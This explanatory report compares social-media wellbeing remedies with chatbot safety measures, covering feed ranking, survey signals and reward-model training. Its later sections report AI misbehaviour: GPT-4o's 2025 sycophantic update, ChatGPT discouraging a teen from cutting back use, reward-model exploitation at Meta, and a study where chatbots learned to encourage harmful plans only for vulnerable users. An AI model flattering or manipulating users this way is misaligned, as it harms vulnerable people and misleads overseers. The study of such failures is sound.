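# Applying Social-Media Wellbeing Remedies to Chatbots

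## Feeds, chatbots and the remedies at issue

Social-media companies have added features meant to limit harm to vulnerable users, especially teenagers. They survey users on whether their time was worthwhile, remind them to take breaks, check their ages, give parents controls, refer people in distress to hotlines, and follow expert guidelines on how to speak publicly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Chatbot companies began building their own versions in 2025. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and Character.AI did so for its service, where people chat with AI characters.

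A remedy that helps in a video feed may target something that a chatbot conversation lacks. Whether it does depends on how a feed selects the next post and how a chatbot generates its next reply.

### How a feed arrives at the next post

Feed ranking is the automatic ordering of posts or videos by predicted user response. X (2026), the platform that used to be Twitter, has described its own system in public, following a code release that PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. For each candidate post, a model takes the user's history of likes, replies and other actions and estimates the probability of fifteen responses: that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, block its author, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

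score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as one that stops a single author from filling the feed, the highest-scoring posts go to the top. An engagement signal is behaviour that a platform treats as a sign of interest.

X's description gives no values for the weights, but Twitter published an older formula in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays a reading of that formula by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. In his reading, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply counted as 27 retweets. If a retweet is worth one point, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 points to a post's score, and a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.27. A post with a small chance of provoking a reply could therefore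 outrank one that the user would probably have enjoyed more.

Of the fifteen entries on X's list, dwell time matters most for users in distress. It measures how long a user lingers on an item, so the user doesn't have to choose to press anything. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the 2023 formula appeared to leave it out. He approved, because ranking on such signals amplifies material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. The 2026 list includes dwell time, but its weight is not public.

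What people engage with can differ from what they care about, even when nobody is unwell. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. People respond to posts that anger them, and the ranking algorithm then shows them more of those posts.

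### Distress counted as interest

The same thing can happen with sadness. Suppose a lonely fifteen-year-old stops for half a minute on a video about feeling empty. The app records a long dwell time, which raises the predicted probability that she will dwell on similar videos. Their scores rise, and they move up her feed. She then sees more of them and has more chances to stop, and each stop raises the estimate again. The scoring treats a pause out of enjoyment the same as a pause out of recognition or dread. She could mute or block the author, but that takes a deliberate act.

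TikTok has not published weights of this kind, so researchers have to probe its feed from outside. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts and found that watch time was central to the recommendations, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), a more recent audit that bears directly on the misreading of distress, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first seven days of January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for expressions of distress ("I feel depressed and lonely") and half for help ("depression help"). After that, the accounts differed only in how long they watched. One group watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds, another skipped them and lingered on everything else, and the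 last watched every video for the same six to eight seconds.

Watching behaviour affected the amount of mental-health content in the feed far more than the initial search did. Mental-health videos eventually made up about 45% of the daily feed for accounts that lingered on them, whichever search they had started from, compared with 11 to 13% for accounts that skipped them and roughly 16 to 20% for neutral accounts. The search did affect the type of content. Among lingering accounts, those that had asked for help saw more supportive than potentially harmful material, while those that had voiced distress saw the reverse. Accounts that had asked for help still kept receiving potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

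The labelling in that audit was rough. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms), measured against a human annotator, was 77% for mental-health videos and only about 65% for harmful ones. The comparison between groups should still hold, since the same errors affected all of them. A larger limitation is that the "users" were software, so the audit shows how TikTok's feed responds to lingering on a video but cannot show that distressed people linger.

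Most evidence on real users concerns eating disorders. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, summarise an earlier study led by Griffiths, in which users donated TikTok data covering over a million videos. People with eating disorders were slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting videos and much more likely to receive them. Griffiths and colleagues infer that passive signals such as watch time drive the difference, which is reasonable but remains unconfirmed because TikTok's system is closed. Interviews are consistent with this. Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, interviewed 17 young people in Britain who had experience of disordered eating, and one theme was "View One, See More". Whether such a feed makes an illness worse over months is far less certain. Griffiths and colleagues found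 short-term experiments in which exposure lowered young women's body satisfaction, but few long-term studies, and those had serious weaknesses.

A feed remedy has a fairly definite target. A platform can change a weight in the ranking formula, demote a category of video, or add a term based on what users report in surveys rather than what they click.

### How a chatbot arrives at its next reply

A chatbot generates a new reply to each message, for that one user, and has no stock of posts to rank. Its language model produces the reply piece by piece, computing which bit of text should come next from the conversation so far, the company's standing instructions and, if a memory feature is on, notes from earlier chats.

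Companies shape these replies in advance. After a model has learned from a large body of text, people judge samples of its output, and the company adjusts the model towards the kinds of replies they favoured. This usually involves a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a reply is. An approval signal is a user's immediate verdict on a reply, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two versions. Like dwell time, it is an unreliable measure of what is good for the user, because a reply can please someone as they read it without being good for them. A model that learns from such verdicts can drift into sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

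The two feedback loops work differently, however. A girl's pauses change what her own feed shows her, and in the TikTok audit this happened within a day. A chatbot company pools approval signals from many users, and these change the model for everyone once the company retrains it. Within an evening, a chatbot adapts to one person mainly through the text of their conversation. If she writes in despair, the model generates its next reply partly from those despairing words.

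Companies collect these verdicts in live conversations, sometimes when the user appears to be in crisis. *ChatGPT for Teens* is an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research body within the American non-profit Common Sense Media. Its testers posed as teenagers, and deep into a simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT showed them two answers and asked, "Which response do you prefer?" The Institute did not establish what OpenAI does with such preferences, but found that the company may train its models on teenagers' chats unless the teenager or a parent opts out.

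### Where the two products part ways

Because a feed selects from existing posts, a platform can label, remove or demote a video before most users see it. X, for example, runs filters for violence, spam and muted keywords around its ranking step. A chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, so nobody can review them ahead of time. The company has to shape the model's general behaviour through training and instructions, or run a second program over the conversation as it unfolds. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for users aged 13 to 17, as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features layered on the ordinary product, with no separate app or model. A moderator's decision about a video applies to every copy of it, but a chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next, so one good answer doesn't guarantee another. When testers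 used "gay" as an insult, ChatGPT joked back on one account and objected to the word on another.

A chatbot has better information about a user's distress than a feed does. A feed must mostly infer a user's state from pauses and swipes, while people tell a chatbot outright. Even when the accounts in the TikTok audit searched for terms about loneliness, watch time soon outweighed those searches. The Institute's invented teenagers disclosed self-harm or suicidal thoughts to chatbots in their first few messages, much as real teenagers might. But some users disguise what they want, and one of the test personas recast a refused question about self-harm as a school project. Telling a chatbot about distress also doesn't by itself alert a parent or change the account's settings, and those steps need separate detection.

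A feed can also leave something out. If a platform demotes a video about self-harm, another video takes its place, and the user never learns of the decision. A chatbot has to answer the message it receives, and a frightened person will read meaning into any answer, including a refusal, a hotline number or a change of subject. Demotion therefore has no real counterpart in a chatbot. The nearest equivalent is a better reply, which someone has to specify. Mistakes also matter more, because a user who wanted help with an essay will notice a crisis message, whereas users don't miss a harmless video that was wrongly demoted.

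The last difference is that a chatbot's replies can argue against the remedy, which has no precedent in feeds. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, the reply took the friends' concern seriously and then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." A break reminder shown beside that sentence would conflict with it, and the chatbot's message would be the more personal of the two. The next video in a feed may tempt a user to ignore a reminder, but it cannot discuss the reminder with her. Conversation could equally support the remedy, since a chatbot, unlike a pop-up, can explain why a pause is a good idea or ask who else is at home.

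### Four questions for every remedy

These differences cut across the familiar list of remedies, so the names are a poor guide to what will transfer. "Parental controls" covers a time lock, which works the same way on any app, as well as an alert about a child's state of mind, which depends on what the software can detect. The same four questions therefore apply to each remedy:

1. What does it act on?
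2. Does that thing exist in a chatbot?
3. What signal does it need in order to work?
4. Has anyone tested it, in a feed or in a chatbot?

Demoting harmful posts changes their place in a ranked list. A chatbot has no such list, so the inquiry ends at the second question unless someone redesigns the remedy. A break reminder acts on the length of a session, which both products have, and needs little more than a clock. Whether it carries over depends on the fourth question, where standards of proof vary widely. A company may report that many users stopped after seeing a reminder, but some of them would have stopped anyway. A better design is a holdout experiment, in which the company withholds the feature from a random group of users and compares them with the rest. In the strict sense, a remedy carries over only when it works in a chatbot by the same causal path as in a feed and there is evidence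 that it does.

### The measures and their dates

OpenAI and Character.AI moved quickly once they started, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, counted three OpenAI posts on teenagers within two weeks of September 2025. A month later, Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that Character.AI would end open-ended chat for minors, meaning free conversation with a character rather than a structured story or game. Two OpenAI posts, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), cover most of the additions of summer 2026. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT that October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*.

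| Date | Company | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Plan for age prediction; parental controls | J |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | Daily time limit for under-18s; age-assurance system (announced) | Nolan |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s (deadline) | Nolan |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | Youth AI Safety Institute |
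| 16 July 2026 | OpenAI | More frequent break reminders for teenagers; wider parental notifications | OpenAI |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens; revised under-18 rules for model behaviour | OpenAI |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI | Eating-disorder notifications to parents | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 7 October 2026 | OpenAI | First report on teenagers' use | The Straits Times |

Companies sometimes announce features before launching them. OpenAI promised the eating-disorder notifications on 18 August, and they went live more than three weeks later.

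### The outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Companies released most of these measures with little independent evidence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of 7 October 2026, the broadest outside check on OpenAI's measures, rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, although some of the protections worked.

The Institute used the launch of ChatGPT for Teens as a natural experiment. Its testers ran a set of prompts between 13 July and 17 August 2026, before the new mode was in place, and repeated it on the same kinds of accounts between 25 August and 28 September. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each period. In the first period they used only paid accounts, some with a stated age of 13 and a link to a parent's account, others with a stated age of 17 and no link. In the second they added free accounts, other ages between 13 and 17, and, to test age prediction,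 several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Separate sets of prompts covered homework, emotional attachment to the chatbot, and alerts to parents.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of the 390 prompts in the mental-health battery called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the user to a specific professional, pointed to a general medical resource or encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult. A panel of four experts, including practising child psychiatrists and a developmental-behavioural paediatrician, separately scored the quality of the replies, and at least three of them reviewed each prompt.

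The design has weaknesses, most of which the Institute acknowledges. The test windows came one after the other, so a change in the underlying model between July and September could have produced any difference between them. This undermines claims about what the new mode caused much more than claims about how ChatGPT behaved in September, which is what a parent would want to know. The Institute did not calculate inter-rater agreement, a measure of how often independent judges give the same score. This matters for the quality ratings but hardly at all for whether a reply contained a hotline number. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area and represented teenagers in crisis invented by adults. The testers did not try voice mode, image generation or group chats.

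Common Sense Media has competing interests in its assessment of ChatGPT. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the Institute, but the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) notes that the group also sponsored the California chatbot law that the assessment used to measure ChatGPT. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) adds that the group takes money from other technology companies whose products it evaluates.

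OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual accuracy but had no say over the findings, and it disputes part of the method. It says most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active. Parent and teen accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, but OpenAI added this requirement to its help pages only after seeing the draft. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the company also contends a technical fault may have delayed messages. The Institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation. It has not said how many were in each group, so the dispute over the dedicated alert test remains unresolved. The objection applies less to the rest of the assessment, since a delay in linking a parent's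 account does not obviously affect whether ChatGPT names a hotline in its reply to a child.

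## Wellbeing surveys as a ranking signal in feeds

Dwell time is an ambiguous signal, and even a deliberate action such as a like can mislead. Meta has found that some users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts of that kind. One way to correct for this is to ask people what they thought of a post, as several large platforms do.

### From a question to a ranking score

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used item-level surveys. These surveys cover a single post or video, for instance whether it was worth the user's time, while user-level surveys cover someone's overall experience of the platform or their life. Only item-level answers can go straight into a ranking formula, because they are about the individual items the formula ranks.

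Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses surveys to rank its short videos. Every day, the app shows one question in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with a scale from 1 to 5. A small minority of users produces most likes and comments, but random sampling at least gives quieter users a chance to answer.

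Most users never see the question for most videos, so Meta trains a small model to predict the missing answers. Meta reduces each rating to a yes or a no, and the model estimates the probability of a yes for any user and any video. Its inputs include the main ranking system's predictions about that user's behaviour. YouTube does much the same with ratings of one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions against them.

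The company then adds the predicted answer to the ranking score and tests the new ranking against the old in a randomised experiment.

The predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 is a perfect match, so they account for about 4% of the variation in those answers. Meta reports better results. When its model identifies a video as matching someone's interests, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the rules it replaced.

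### How the weight decides the order

Suppose a feed has two posts to place. Post A has a predicted dwell time of 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and a predicted survey value of 0.2, so the user will probably stare at it and regret it. Post B has a predicted dwell time of 0.4 and a predicted survey value of 0.7. If dwell time has a weight of 1 and the survey has a weight of w, the scores are:

A = 0.8 + 0.2w  
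B = 0.4 + 0.7w

| Survey weight (w) | Score of A | Score of B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | B |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.80 | B |

The order flips at a survey weight of 0.8. Below that, the platform can truthfully say it uses surveys in its ranking, but the user still sees A first. The survey answers don't determine the right weight, so the company has to choose it. With equal weights, B leads by only 0.1, so if the model has overestimated B's survey value by more than that, the feed puts the wrong post on top.

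*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, gives a more cautious rule that changes a post's score only when its predicted survey value is extreme. A post above 0.76 gets a fixed boost, and a post below 0.38 loses a fixed fraction of the shortfall. Under that rule, post B, at 0.7, keeps its score of 0.4. Post A loses at most 0.18, so it stays first with at least 0.62. The real scores may run on a different scale, so this example only illustrates how little a survey signal can change a ranking when a company applies it gently.

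### What the tests found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether a feed built on engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in shuffled order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

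Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread), but rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also favoured tweets that expressed anger, by 0.47 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by those answers. The re-sorted feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. No one used this feed, and with only about twenty tweets to choose from, it may look quite different from what a platform could build. Still, it suggests that people's considered answers have biases of their own. YouTube concedes that its surveys have a related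 problem, since a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, the company therefore lets separate judgements of quality override the surveys.

The companies themselves have run almost all the live tests. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In Meta's recent test on Reels, which covered more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The improvement in ratings is unsurprising, since Meta had trained the model to predict answers to that kind of question. The rise in engagement is more informative because it means the survey signal did not reduce activity.

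*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a seven-day test on another short-video platform, where satisfied answers and time in the app rose together. The industry uses the word "satisfaction" loosely, however. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which describes a later test of a refinement to that method, reports gains on "user satisfaction metrics" consisting of return visits, time in the app, videos watched, likes, follows, forwards and comments. These all measure use, and an engineer trying to keep people scrolling would track them too.

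### The cost in visits

Using survey answers to rank posts can reduce how often people visit. In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad, and demoted those posts. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel saw an internal summary of the results, which they describe in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). The model reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which demoted more posts but each of them less strongly. It left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changes its feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the stated reason in the summary for trying the weaker version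 was the fall in visits.

According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), executives care most about whether people keep coming back over the long run, and would give up a lot of clicks and viewing for that. YouTube, for instance, accepted a 20% drop in views when it started counting watch time. A company might therefore keep a survey signal that shortens sessions, but probably not one that reduces the number of visits.

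Short tests make this worse. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies typically run launch experiments for one or two weeks. A team working to that schedule would have seen only the loss. (YouTube was acting on a quality label there, and I know of no reason in principle why a survey signal would behave differently, but nobody has published the equivalent long test.)

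Pressure to protect visits also affects which survey question a company asks. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions: whether the video was worth the user's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question across 18 countries, then tested which answers helped predict whether someone would come back the next day. Without survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding the "worth your time" answers did not change that figure, while adding the answers about returning raised it to 83%.

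The researchers built the question about returning into the ranking. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey signals help platforms retain users, so this evidence is new, though the effect is very small. Of the three questions, this one served the company best, but it is also the furthest from asking whether the user is all right. Someone who compulsively watches videos about feeling empty could honestly answer that she is very likely to return for more.

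### Who answers

All of this depends on people answering, and few do. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes a survey inside an online product with a response rate of about 0.6%. It defines nonresponse bias as the average for the whole population minus the average for those who replied. If r is the response rate, that works out as:

bias = (1 − r) × (average of non-respondents − average of respondents)

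If 0.6% of users answer a survey, the bias in its average is 99.4% of the gap between those who answer and those who don't. A low response rate does no harm if the two groups feel the same, but they often don't. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to infer how silent customers of a chat-based help service would have rated it, and concluded that most of them were probably dissatisfied, unlike the customers who replied. Those ratings were inferred and came from a help service rather than a feed, but the finding raises the concern that surveys could miss distressed users.

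*USM* (2024), a study of surveys in recommendation systems, found that more active users are more likely to answer, and corrected for this with inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to reply. Suppose 1,000 keen users answer 10% of the time and 80% of them are satisfied, while 1,000 reluctant users answer 2% of the time and 40% of them are satisfied. The platform receives 120 answers, 88 of them favourable, which suggests that 73% of users are satisfied. Counting each keen answer 10 times and each reluctant answer 50 times gives the true figure of 60%.

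Weighting corrects only for differences the platform can observe. Bakhshi and colleagues adjusted for age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. If depressed users answer less often than others of the same age and activity, the weighted results will still underrepresent their views. The prediction model may then compound the error. Meta's model estimates survey answers partly from predicted behaviour. If it was trained mostly on people who linger on what they enjoy, it could wrongly predict that distressed users enjoy what they linger on.

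### A good video and a good life

Even perfect answers about individual videos would miss the effect of watching many similar ones. A girl with an eating disorder might sincerely say that each of forty dieting videos was worth her time. Each video would get a high survey value, and the score would not account for the others she had watched. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers a single recommendation, not the session around it.

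A survey about a user's life could detect harm but would not identify its cause. In a randomised experiment, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections reported feeling better afterwards (Allcott, 2019). This is evidence about Facebook as a whole, and it gives an engineer no way to score a particular post. A platform can therefore use such survey answers to judge a change to its ranking system, but can hardly use them to rank individual posts.

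When platforms measure how ranking changes affect wellbeing, they usually find little or no effect. In Cunningham and colleagues' summary, ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A shift of 0.05 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to favour "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it.

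The largest recent field experiment fits this pattern, although it did not use survey signals. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Five alternative rankings used software classifiers and other rules to promote or add constructive posts and reliable news. Political hostility fell slightly, but wellbeing did not change, and people reported marginally worse experiences on the platforms. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

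These null results are weaker evidence about vulnerable users than they appear. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos, for example, are harmless to most viewers but may harm someone with an eating disorder. They also report that platforms can meet narrower aims more easily, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, even when they can't raise general wellbeing. Some platforms ask about a whole session when the user next opens the app, which covers more than a single video but less than the user's life as a whole. YouTube has also tried to address accumulated exposure more directly, by changing its recommender to reduce the "unhealthy" content reaching the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

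## User ratings and wellbeing surveys as training targets for chatbots

A company could in principle use survey answers to help decide what to reward when it trains a chatbot, even though a chatbot has no ranking formula to add them to. So far, companies have found it much easier to reward users' approval.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed chatbot

Meta offers AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company trains them. Annotators read a conversation, see two possible replies and choose the more engaging one. Meta then trains a reward model to give each reply a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people would choose:

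P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, and Meta trains a separate model to estimate the probability that a user will give one, based on the conversation and the reply.

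During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies to a message, the reward model scores them in place of people, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Meta also penalises the chatbot for differing too much from its earlier versions. A gentler method, rejection sampling, generates several replies, keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold, and trains the chatbot to imitate it.

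Companies usually combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. As in a feed, the weight given to each signal affects which replies score highest. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. The honest reply gets the higher total as long as approval has less than half the weight of the main signal. If approval has more weight than that, training pushes the chatbot towards flattery.

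### What approval has in common with dwell time

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies have to pay annotators but get users' ratings free. Ratings are also immediate and apply to a single reply, which makes it clear what to reinforce in training. Dwell time has the same advantages for social-media feeds.

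User ratings and wellbeing surveys are easy to mistake for measures of benefit. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals. The chatbot answers that the other person is probably just busy, and the user approves each time because the answer is comforting and may be true. Repeating this answer over weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, and the delay would not show up in ratings of single replies.

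A thumbs-up is deliberate, unlike a pause on a video. But Meta also modelled whether the user sends another message within ten minutes, a passive signal much closer to dwell time. People may send another message because they are enjoying the conversation or because they are too upset to stop.

In one respect approval is the riskier signal, because training on it changes what the chatbot writes and can produce new forms of flattery.

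### GPT-4o in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

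OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. It did not report testing the update with each change removed in turn, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

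It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood OpenAI to mean that it had added such a reward for the first time, and he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky". But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier account, describes ratings as a routine part of training its models. A Wall Street Journal article, which I know only from excerpts in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between two replies, a comparison that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. If that is right, user approval shaped the model well beyond a single update.

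OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem in different ways:

| Test | What it showed | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good results | None of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No reported obstacle to launch | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers |
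| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It relied on ratings, preferences and usage |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judged the model partly on thumbs ratings after training it partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to win it in a trial too, whether or not it is better for people.

Most of the changes OpenAI announced afterwards concerned testing. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, and treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good. It also said it was revising how it used feedback in training to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

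### Meta's experience with user signals

Meta's paper describes an open effort to increase engagement, measured by how regularly and how much people used its characters. If approval signals are misleading for a company with that goal, they should be even less trustworthy for one that cares about wellbeing.

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. The predictions for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-ups worked best, and in a small study they agreed closely with the reward model built from annotators' choices. The researchers still concluded that such models were unsuitable for optimising directly in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could exploit four biases in them.

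One problem was delayed feedback. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. This is bad for conversations about distress, where a good reply to someone who writes that they can't do this any more may well begin by asking what they mean. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-night wishes are common, and the model came to associate flattery with approval.

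The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict a rating from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the reply. Finally, the model relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A reply to a cheerful user could therefore get credit for cheerfulness it had not caused.

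Meta kept its predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up, but only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies in rejection sampling. The annotator-based reward model remained the main guide for reinforcement learning. This gives user signals some influence without training the chatbot directly to maximize them. Nie and colleagues say it is still an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

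They also cite the twelfth version of their model, which failed. A reward model trained on ordinary users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day randomised test with real users, the regularity of use barely changed (+0.05%) and the amount of use fell by 2.9%.

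Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. The chatbot had learned to write replies that the first reward model scored highly, including kinds of reply that it scored unreliably. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning, and aims for a preference rate of about 60% and no more than 65%. The next three versions had positive results again. The paper does not say that Meta trained the failed version on thumbs-ups, so the failure is better evidence about reward models in general than about thumbs-ups. A reward model built from wellbeing surveys could fail in the same way.

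Meta caught the mistake because it also measured actual use, separately from its reward models. But that measure could only detect a loss of engagement. The previous version had increased the amount of use by 18.2%, which counted as a success, and the test could not show whether the extra conversation had done people any good. The paper's main measures of reply quality include positive sentiment and preachiness, but not sycophancy or users' wellbeing.

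### When a few users reward harmful replies

Average approval can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and colleagues tested this by training small language models on feedback from simulated users. They began with a model that its developer had already trained to be safe, then repeatedly had it talk to the simulated users and retrained it on their positive and negative ratings. In one setting, users discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs.

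When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage violence, drug use and theft. The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable, describing them in their background information as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background information did not describe them as gullible.

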